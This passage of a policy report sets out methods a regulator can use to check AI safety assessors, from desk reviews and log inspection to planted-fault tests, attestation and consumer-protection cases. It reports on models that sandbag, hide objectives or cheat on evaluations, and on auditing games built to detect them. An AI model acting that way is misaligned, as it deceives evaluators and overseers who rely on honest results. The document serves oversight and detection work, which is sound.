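A regulator should start with the check that requires the least from the developer and move to a more demanding one only if an important question remains. Choosing which assessors to check is a separate problem. The effort figures below are rough estimates for a single assessment of a single model.

| Check | What the regulator needs | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | The unredacted report and its supporting file | One or two experts for a week or two |
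| Inspection of logs | The assessor's transcripts and the developer's server records | Days to weeks, less with AI tools |
| Re-run of a sample | The version of the model that the assessor tested | Days for short questions, months for long tasks |
| Parallel assessor | A second team with the same access | As much as the original assessment |
| Planted faults | Models with known faults, which someone must build | A few hundred hours for each assessor examined |
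| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and software at the developer | Heavy at the start, light for each later test |

### Desk review

In a desk review, an expert reads the report and its supporting file without running any tests. The expert checks that the totals match the underlying results, that dates and version numbers agree, that there were enough trials to support the stated conclusion, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence.

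A report can get every figure right and still fail to support its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which does not mean that the risk was high. METR reviewed another Anthropic document from the same month more favorably. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

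A desk reviewer can judge an assessment only by its file, so an invented file will pass if it is internally consistent. A thin file may reflect nothing worse than bad habits, since Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers often treat documentation as optional and keep poor logs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report

METR's work in autumn 2026 shows how much doubt can remain after good experts have checked an argument. In the misalignment section of its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic built its case from eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Two of the claims were that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. *Making sense of the misalignment risk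 model* explains that part of the case treats the absence of evidence for such misalignment as evidence against it. But a model that underperforms on purpose is hard to detect.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

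The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer with only the public version would have been more reassured.

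A regulator should record separately whether a conclusion is probably true and whether the stated evidence supports it. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the evidence Anthropic gave for it. The regulator should also record why it accepted a conclusion. If the reason was the model's limited ability, the regulator would have to look again at the next major model, which may be more capable.

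METR had far more access for its next reviews, published on November 5. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's staff disagreed on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

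Outsiders can't check most of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. His reason is serious, but readers of the public version must now trust METR on points where they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So a government expert with the full file might disagree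 with METR even if neither had made a mistake.

### Inspecting the logs

A log inspection examines the test records behind the report, which show each prompt and answer, the time, the model version and the grade. The regulator should ask the assessor for its transcripts and the developer for its server records, then compare them. If the developer's servers recorded 640 requests during a test that the assessor describes as 500 prompts, the regulator should ask for an explanation of the other 140. They may have been practice runs, or trials left out because their results were unwelcome.

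Grading deserves most of the inspector's attention. Assessors often use another AI model to decide whether an answer counts as a failure, and according to Ryan, Anthropic advised in November that such graders be validated against human experts. Suppose an assessor reports that a model gave dangerous answers to 5 of 500 prompts. The regulator picks 100 of the other 495 transcripts at random, has an expert read them, and finds 2 more dangerous answers. If the rest are similar, the assessor missed about 10 failures, and the true count is closer to 15 than 5. Because the sample is small, the number missed could be anywhere from 2 to about 35. But the regulator can now ask the assessor about two specific transcripts, which is often more useful than a better estimate.

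AI tools can read far more transcripts than people can. In 2025 METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this caught many cases of the model cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered METR's "assurance checklist", which raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading, but such answers depend on the developer's honesty. Logs also don't show how a model would have responded to prompts that nobody tried, and comparing two sets of records achieves little if the assessor and developer fabricated them together.

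### Re-running a sample

The regulator has to run some prompts itself to learn whether a result holds up. It needs the model version the assessor tested, with the same settings and safeguards, so a statute or settlement should require developers to keep that version for a fixed period. The regulator should run a random sample of the assessor's prompts and a separate batch of new prompts of the same kind. If the assessor's claim is about real conversations, the new batch must contain whole conversations. Anthropic's researchers argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, which would make this step much cheaper.

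Suppose the regulator runs 300 fresh prompts against the model from the earlier example and finds 12 failures. That is a failure rate of 4%, compared with the assessor's 1% (5 in 500).

The assessor's figure was uncertain to begin with. For 5 failures in 500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. An assessor that reported "1%" without that range overstated its precision but did not lie.

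If the true rate were exactly 1%, the regulator should expect about 3 failures in 300 prompts. The chance of finding 12 or more is

P(12 or more) = the sum, for k from 12 to 300, of C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300 − k),

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 300. The answer is about 6 in 100,000. In a press release that would look like proof. It overstates the case, because nobody knows that the true rate is exactly 1%. At 2.3%, the top of the assessor's range, 12 or more failures would turn up nearly 5 times in 100.

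A fairer test allows for chance in both samples. Fisher's exact test takes the combined total of 17 failures in 800 prompts, assumes a single failure rate for all of them, and calculates how often chance alone would divide the failures between the 500 prompts and the 300 at least this unevenly. The result is about 9 times in 1,000, which is good evidence that the two tests measured different rates, though far weaker than a probability of 6 in 100,000 would be. A regulator that checked 100 honest assessors this way would expect to see a gap this unlikely about once by chance.

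An assessor's lawyer may point out that the two ranges overlap, since the regulator's runs from about 2.1% to 6.9%. But results with overlapping ranges can still differ, and Fisher's test shows a clear difference here. A small re-run that finds no gap does not show that the assessor's figure is right, either. If the assessor's test measured 1% and the true rate is 2%, each sample would need about 2,300 prompts to give the regulator an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 prompts, the regulator would usually miss it.

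Even a real gap does not prove dishonesty. The developer may have updated the model or a filter between the tests. The regulator's prompts may be harder than the assessor's, or its expert may have judged a vague answer dangerous when the assessor passed it. The assessor's prompts may also have leaked into the model's training data.

The regulator can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If the same version still fails about 1% of the time when the assessor's own prompts are run again, then the fresh prompts are probably harder or the old ones leaked. If one expert grades both sets of transcripts and the gap shrinks, the two sides used different definitions of failure. Evidence of dishonesty is mostly in the logs: transcripts that nobody can produce, test dates earlier than the tested version, or dozens of obvious failures marked as passes.

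### Claims of no failures

The 300 clean attempts in the earlier hospital example were consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 100. In general, if the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Zero failures in n trials therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

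To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If the model fails once, the assessor needs about 4,700 trials in total. Repeating the same prompts helps less than running new ones. Suppose an assessor runs 300 prompts 10 times each, and each prompt either always or never makes the model fail. Those 3,000 trials give no more information than running each prompt once, so even with no failures the assessor can claim only a rate below 1 in 100.

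A regulator challenging such a claim needs the same care. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a re-run of 300 prompts will find at least one failure about 26% of the time. A single failure is therefore weak evidence against the assessor, though the regulator should still read the transcript. Three or more failures would occur in only about 4 of every 1,000 such re-runs, so the assessor should have to explain that result.

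An assessor can run 3,000 trials when each is a short question. When each trial is a task that takes an AI agent several hours, the assessor might manage only a few dozen, which can at best rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 10. An assessor that claims such an agent misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks must be relying on some argument beyond the trial results, and the regulator should ask to see it.

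### Parallel assessors

A regulator can also have two assessors examine the same model at the same time, with the same access, and keep them apart until both have reported. This makes each assessor wary of softening a finding and shows how much a result depends on who did the testing. It also doubles the cost and ties up scarce experts, so it suits only the few models whose failure would do the most damage.

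The teams should use different methods. In one set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that stages conversations to probe a model. With the transcripts, the investigator spotted a hidden habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat with the model. But it spotted a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 by chatting. Two assessors who both relied on Petri would tend to agree and miss the same things, and a regulator might mistake their agreement for confirmation. Where two teams disagree, the regulator has to investigate as it would after a re-run, starting by checking whether both tested the same version and counted failures the same way.

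### Planted faults

A proficiency test examines the assessor. The examiner plants a fault in a model, gives the assessor the model without describing the fault, and checks whether the assessor finds it.

The best-known trial of the idea took place in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams that knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, as most outside assessors do.

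*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test set by the UK AI Security Institute. One group prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed how capable they were in tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second group of three or four people had to tell which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, it had judged one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

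A proficiency test should therefore include models with no planted fault, or an assessor could pass by reporting a fault in every model. The institute's game also penalized unexplained guesses by requiring the second group to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. An AI regulator should adopt that rule, because a correct guess that the assessor can't explain is of little use to anyone who must act on its report.

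AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models, made auditing games more like a standard examination, but its results also show how much the difficulty depends on the examiner's choices. With its best tool, the AI investigator succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. That tool's advantage largely disappeared on the models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. The investigator could also make ten guesses in each run, which an assessor writing a report could not. Pass rates from different examinations are therefore hard to compare unless the examiners use the same models and scoring.

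A regulator learns little from one planted fault, because a good assessor can miss it and a poor one can find it by luck. Suppose a good assessor finds 80% of faults of a given difficulty and a poor one finds 40%. With five models and a pass mark of four, the good assessor passes about 74% of the time and the poor one about 9%. With ten models and a pass mark of seven, they pass about 88% and 5% of the time. At the pace of the UK institute's game, ten models would take an assessor at least 320 person-hours, a heavy load for a group with a few dozen staff. A regulator could reasonably spread the test over two years and let assessors reuse a good result with several authorities.

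Planted faults are also imperfect copies of natural ones. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model trained directly to hide its abilities resembles the work of a malicious developer, and that accidental sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch. Examiners will also need unpublished models, since anyone can download and study the AuditBench set. An assessor that knows it is being examined will try harder than it might for a paying client. The auditors in Gujarat could take accurate readings but often did not. To test for that, the regulator would need the developer's help to slip a model with a planted fault into the assessor's ordinary work without warning.

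### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that the machine's owner can't ordinarily read or change. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, containing a digital fingerprint of the software it loaded. If the chip measured both the test program and the model, a regulator can check the signature against the chip maker's key and match the fingerprints to confirm that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular result. This doesn't require the developer to hand over the model or the assessor to reveal its questions. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download.

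Attestation would make it much harder for a developer to secretly substitute a safer version of its model for the test, or for an assessor to edit the output or copy results from another client. If the developer's ordinary servers also produced attestations, a customer could confirm that it was using the version the assessor had tested. Desk reviews and logs do not provide that confirmation.

Setting up attestation takes substantial engineering work, especially for a frontier model that runs across many chips at once. A genuine attestation also doesn't show that a test was good, because a chip will sign the results of four days of weak elicitation just as it would those of 20 days of hard work.

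The security of the method also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract the keys behind such signatures, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. In an AI assessment, the developer or its cloud supplier usually has that access, and the developer has the most reason to cheat. A regulator can ask for attestations where a developer already has suitable chips, but it should keep reading the transcripts.

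## Finding bad assessors

Even a desk review of one assessment takes an expert a week or more, so a small agency can examine only a few assessments closely each year. It needs a way to choose which assessors to examine, and the table compares six. The estimates of staff time are rough and assume an agency with three full-time staff, who together work about 5,000 hours a year.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Likely cost |
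|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | False advertising, missing reports, broken promises | Shallow tests, which customers can't recognise | About 500 hours a year |
| Whistleblowers | Invented evidence, buried findings, pressure from clients | Firms whose staff are loyal, afraid or unaware of the problem | Little to receive; 100 hours or more to investigate a serious tip |
| Routine inspection | Copied text, thin files, unsupported conclusions | False files that are consistent | 2 hours for a quick read, about 80 for a full review |
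| Look-back after an incident | Risks that the assessor overlooked or agreed to leave out | Poor work that has not yet led to known harm | 100 to 300 hours an incident |
| Compulsory information orders | Patterns across the trade, such as assessors that never fail a client | Anything nobody wrote down | Several hundred hours a round, and more for the recipients |
| Undercover submission | Sellers that promise a pass | Assessors of frontier models, who know all their clients | 100 to 200 hours, plus the assessor's fee |

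### Waiting for complaints in New York

New York City has relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Each year an independent auditor must check how an employer's tool treats different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not an expert in AI, and had received no new resources for the job from the previous administration (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

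In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Because most test calls never got through, the low number of complaints was no evidence that employers were obeying the law.

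The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the public posting. These remain potential violations because the department declined to investigate them all fully, but the difference is too large for the department's review to have been adequate. Its reviewers could easily have used its own enforcement workbook and consulted the city's technology office, which was available to advise them, but they did neither.

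The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

The department's resources have since grown. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly the FTC's head of consumer protection, and a new analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division will work on all of the department's cases. Its effect on hiring audits is not yet known.

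More staff will not solve a problem that *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) identified soon after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two employers could use the same tool and only one might need an audit. Other employers may have commissioned an audit and withheld an embarrassing result.

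California's AB 1405 has a similar weakness. Whether it covers an audit depends partly on the audit's purpose, so an assessor's absence from the state register will not by itself prove a violation. The state could ask assessors that claim an exemption to explain why in a sentence or two, so that investigators have a statement to check.

### California's complaint portal and whistleblower clause

By January 1, 2029, California's Government Operations Agency must let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor on its website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and share reports with other state agencies as enforcement requires. Long retention is useful because vague complaints made years apart may together show a pattern that none of them shows alone.

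By its wording, the portal is for reports about registered auditors, although a firm selling covered audits without registering is probably a more serious offender. The agency should accept reports about such firms too and pass them to the Attorney General. The act lets the agency investigate "upon receiving a report alleging a violation" but doesn't mention routine inspection. It also doesn't say who must write the report, so an agency employee who notices identical wording in two audits could arguably file one. A regulation requiring auditors to produce a sample of files on request would be a safer basis for inspections, though an auditor might challenge it as going beyond the act.

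An assessor's employees know things that no customer can, such as whether anybody ran the tests. Under AB 1405, as CalMatters reproduces it, a registered auditor may not stop employees from taking information to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the portal if they have reasonable cause to believe it indicates a breach of the act. The ban covers employment contracts, so a confidentiality agreement is no defence. The auditor also may not retaliate against employees for these disclosures.

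Industry groups including TechNet opposed the clause in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, they argued that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protect employees who report wrongdoing, and that a second set of rules would confuse people. The protections do overlap, but the clause is still useful because it specifies where employees in this new trade can take complaints, and because the rest of the act makes careless auditing a breach they can report.

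However, the protection is narrow. It covers employees but not contractors, and specialist testing groups use both. It also excludes the developer's staff, who may have watched their managers talk an assessor out of a finding. An employee who thinks a test was too weak would have to show reasonable cause to believe that it fell below "widely recognized industry standards", which hardly exist for frontier models. Because the act's duties mostly concern covered audits, an employee who reports a misleading voluntary evaluation may have to rely on the general law.

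Receiving tips takes few resources, but the agency has to protect the people who send them. An assessor with 30 staff can often guess who reported a detail that only four of them knew. The agency should therefore ask for several complete files, including the one in question, so that its request doesn't reveal the source.

### Routine inspection

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) concludes from the New York review that structured reviews often reveal violations that individual complaints don't. An inspector can begin by reading published reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing the Audits* with every New York hiring audit they could find, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 known auditors.

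Researchers found serious faults just by reading published audits. At least one audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. In others, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. One auditor passed its clients' tools even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Several reports by DCI Consulting Group for different employers contained identical results. That may be innocent, since the law lets auditors pool data from employers that use the same tool, but readers could not tell whether this was the reason.

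Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work, much of it finding the reports. Some employers had posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. If auditors had to send each report to a central archive, an agency would save most of that time.

Financial auditing offers the best evidence on whether inspection improves an assessor's work. Each year, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects every firm that audits more than 100 US-listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, read the files and question the people who did the work. Researchers have found signs that these inspections both improved audits and drove out weak firms.

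Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB. The firms that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, judged by their compliance with the PCAOB's rules and by the findings of earlier reviews. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive, which suggests franker reporting. But the act placed other burdens on auditors besides PCAOB inspections, so inspections may not have caused all of the departures.

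Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) had a better comparison because some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in. Among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that clients might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and tolerated less manipulation of earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of inspection improves the work of firms that stay.

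Driving out weak firms would be riskier in AI than in accounting, because AI developers don't have the many alternatives that clients of the departed accountants had. Inspection would also burden small assessors most, and some of the smallest groups are the most skilled. Inspectors should ask for records that a careful assessor already keeps, not for new forms.

Regulators should also keep secret which assessments they plan to inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and some of its staff reworked the files for those audits. An AI agency should first obtain a full list of an assessor's work, then name its sample on the day it collects the files.

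Publishing inspection results may do less than a regulator would hope. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB's inspection reports had little effect on which auditors clients chose. One possible reason is that the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Another is that companies hiring an auditor may not be looking for a strict one.

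### How many reports to check

Suppose a tenth of an assessor's reports are defective. The arithmetic is the same as for a run of clean trials: the chance that 29 reports picked at random are all sound is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. Checking 29 therefore gives a chance of just over 95% of finding at least one defective report. In general, if the defective share is d, the agency must check n reports, where

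n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d), rounded up.

The number of reports the agency must check grows quickly as defects become rarer, but it shrinks if the agency can pick out the suspicious reports. Suppose a quarter of the assessor's reports show warning signs, such as very short testing periods, wording shared with other clients' reports, or no findings at all. If that quarter contains three quarters of the defective reports, its defect rate is three times the overall rate.

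| Defective share of all reports | Reports to check, picked at random | Reports to check, picked from the suspicious quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 2% | 149 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |

These figures assume that the assessor has issued many reports. If it has issued only a few, the agency must check a larger fraction of them. For example, if two of an assessor's 20 reports are defective, the agency must check 16 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one, so it might as well read all 20.

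The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every defective report. If a tenth of an assessor's reports are defective, a reviewer who notices only half of the defective ones needs 59 reports instead of 29 to have the same chance of finding one. New York's department checked 32 companies, more than enough to find a fault as common as the Comptroller's review suggests, but it reviewed them poorly.

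If an agency picks nine suspicious reports and finds three defective, it has good reason to investigate the assessor, but it can't conclude that a third of the assessor's work is bad. The PCAOB has the same difficulty. It reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, but inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky. An agency should therefore pick some reports at random, perhaps one in four. Random picks will also catch assessors that have learned which signs to avoid.

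Fully reviewing 29 reports at 80 hours each would take one person more than a year. Quickly reading each one to check dates, version numbers and arithmetic and to look for copied wording would take about 58 hours in total. The agency could then save full reviews, and any re-running of technical tests, for the two or three worst reports.

### Look-backs after an incident

After a serious incident, an agency can collect every assessment of the system from the previous year or so and check whether the assessors tested for what went wrong. If they did not, the agency should ask whether they disclosed this in their reports and who decided to leave the test out. This helps a small staff find the files most likely to matter. The internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in would have been a good starting point, because an investigator may learn as much from missing assessments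 as from existing ones.

Harm to a client doesn't prove that the assessor was careless. Suppose 5% of companies suffer a serious incident in an ordinary year. An assessor with 40 clients should then expect two incidents a year, but by luck alone it would have five or more about one year in 20. Among 20 equally careful assessors, one would probably look alarming in any given year. The agency can use incident counts to choose which files to open, but not to judge the work in them.

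The agency should not leave the look-back to the original assessor, which has an obvious reason to blame something outside its scope. An investigator who knows how the break-in happened can too easily conclude that somebody should have tested for it, so the work should be judged against what competent assessors were testing for at the time. A look-back also can't identify assessors whose poor work hasn't yet harmed anyone, and they are probably most of the bad assessors in such a young trade.

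### Compulsory information orders

An agency can also require assessors to answer questions about how they work. In March 2016, the FTC (2016) ordered nine firms to explain how they assessed retailers and other businesses under the security standards for payment cards. Card companies require these assessments for businesses that process more than a million transactions a year. One of the nine firms, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was assessing Facebook's privacy controls at the time. The commissioners voted 4-0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand special reports from companies without accusing them of anything. According to Nilson Report's *FTC Inquires About PCI DSS* (2016), the FTC said it was not responding to a complaint or searching for wrongdoing.

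Ropes & Gray's *FTC Launches Study of Assessment Process for Payment Card Industry Data Security* (2016) lists the questions the FTC sent to firms that assess payment card security. The questions would suit AI assessors with few changes. The FTC asked how long a typical assessment took, how many clients each firm had found compliant and non-compliant, how many had suffered a data breach within a year of being assessed, and whether clients influenced the scope or the drafting of reports. It also demanded the contracts, notes, test results and client correspondence for six sample assessments, including one where the firm had shared a draft with the client and one where it had let the client fix problems before certification.

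Pass and fail counts are probably the most useful of these. A firm that has examined 200 clients and failed none may have careful clients, or may let them correct everything before it signs, and the six files would help show which. An agency issuing similar orders should choose the sample files itself from a complete list, since a firm would offer its best work.

The card industry's list of qualified assessors had 346 firms when the FTC sent orders to nine of them. Dissent (2016) gave this figure in *FTC To Study Credit Card Industry Data Security Auditing* and asked how the FTC had picked the nine. The FTC probably stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally makes federal agencies seek White House approval before they put the same questions to ten or more people or firms. Nine orders covered under 3% of card assessors but would cover most of the organisations that test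 frontier AI models. The FTC's limited authority over nonprofits might keep some of the most important of these organisations out of reach, and a state agency would need its own legal power to issue such orders.

The FTC does not appear to have published a report on what it learned. An agency that issues orders should decide beforehand what it will publish, because unpublished answers don't help customers choose an assessor. Orders also reveal only what firms wrote down or are willing to admit, although lying to a federal agency is risky and a false answer may be easier to prove than a bad assessment.

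### Undercover submissions

An undercover buyer sees how an assessor treats clients when it thinks no one is watching. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip replacement based on a design that manufacturers had recalled worldwide. They presented it to 14 European notified bodies in five countries (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012). Notified bodies certify medical devices and approve them for sale. The reporters' paperwork stated that the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body, yet the design passed (Medindia, *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices More*).

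The approvals, in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, were provisional. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that one certifier's representative said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that the certifier's fee varied with the result.

A spokesman for SGS, one of the certifiers approached, reasonably replied that its full technical review would have found the fault, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. Hungary's health authority investigated the claims about its own certifiers and found no certificate, contract or offer, according to the Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. A regulator needs the signed report, because reporters who stop at the sales meeting can show only what a seller is willing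 to promise.

In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and a company that wanted to test it on people, then applied to three private boards that review the ethics of medical research for a fee. Two boards rejected the study and one approved it, so the test identified one careless reviewer among the three.

An AI agency could test assessors with a customer-service chatbot that it had built to leak personal data. It would set up a small company, buy assessments from several sellers that advertise quick safety seals, and wait for the signed reports. A fake customer at Delve would have quickly learned whether the company wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, as its accusers allege. The agency's staff would need legal authority to use a false identity, and would have to record every conversation and keep the chatbot away from the public.

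Undercover buyers wouldn't work on leading assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, which know everyone who builds a frontier model. The agency would have to rely on planted faults to test them. One failure may not be typical, so the agency should send a second buyer before accusing an assessor of routinely doing bad work.

### Dividing a small agency's year

With 5,000 hours and about ten assessors to watch, the agency might first spend perhaps 700 hours on a round of information orders. These would give it a complete list of each assessor's work, which it needs to draw a sample. Quick reads of up to 29 reports from each assessor would then take about 600 hours, and full reviews of two reports from each about 1,600. Complaints and tips might take 900 hours, and two undercover purchases might take 300. That leaves 900 hours for responding to an incident, which the agency can spend on more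 full reviews if none occurs.

This programme suits a market with only a handful of assessors. If the number grew to 50, the agency would have to stop fully reviewing assessors whose reports raised no suspicion, much as the PCAOB inspects smaller firms less often. It could also save time by requiring reports in a standard format that software can compare, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

The agency's reviews also need checking. Every year or two, an outside body should file test complaints and re-read a sample of the reports the agency passed, as the Comptroller did in New York. If it finds, say, 17 problems where the agency found one, the agency should retrain its reviewers before they read any more reports.

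## Bringing a consumer-protection case over a misleading assessment

Consumer-protection law already forbids misleading commercial claims, so an agency doesn't need an AI statute to act against an assessor that reports tests nobody ran. As of early December 2026, though, no agency appears to have sued an AI safety assessor. The nearest step is an FTC investigation that covers METR as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). The inquiry is not an accusation against METR, which may interest the FTC mainly as a witness because it examined the Hugging Face break-in.

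In the United States, the main federal provision is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone lost money, but it must prove what the seller claimed. An assessment usually involves several claims by different people.

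### Finding the claim

An investigator should collect the exact wording, date and author of each claim made by the assessor and the developer. The assessor describes its work to the developer in a contract or report, and its methods to the public on its website. It may also give the developer a seal or a sentence to use in advertising, and the developer may add a stronger claim of its own.

Courts treat wording such as "AI you can trust" as puffery because it asserts little that anyone could check. "Independent experts test this chatbot every month" makes claims that can be checked, namely that the tests happen monthly and that the testers are both expert and independent. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" can be harmless in one context but a testable product claim in another, such as a sales deck for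 corporate buyers.

A product's name can also count as a claim. In 2026 the FTC charged a small marketing firm, MindSift, over a service called "Active Listening" that did not listen to anything. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the firm misrepresented the service partly "through the use of the service name". An assessor that sells a "Certified Safe" badge should expect the FTC to treat the badge's name the same way.

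Investigators should record claims of independence separately. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies section 5 to endorsements, describe a drug company that pays much of the cost of outside research and then advertises the findings. Under the Guides, the company should disclose the payment, even if the researchers controlled the study, because readers might trust the findings less if they knew about it. A developer that advertises a favourable assessment it paid for is in much the same position.

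### Who was misled, and whether it mattered

In an ordinary false-advertising case, the victim is the seller's customer. An assessor's customer is a developer, which may have wanted a misleading assessment. If the developer knew that the tests were a sham, the assessor didn't deceive it. The people who were deceived, such as hospital buyers, parents and investors, never dealt with the assessor.

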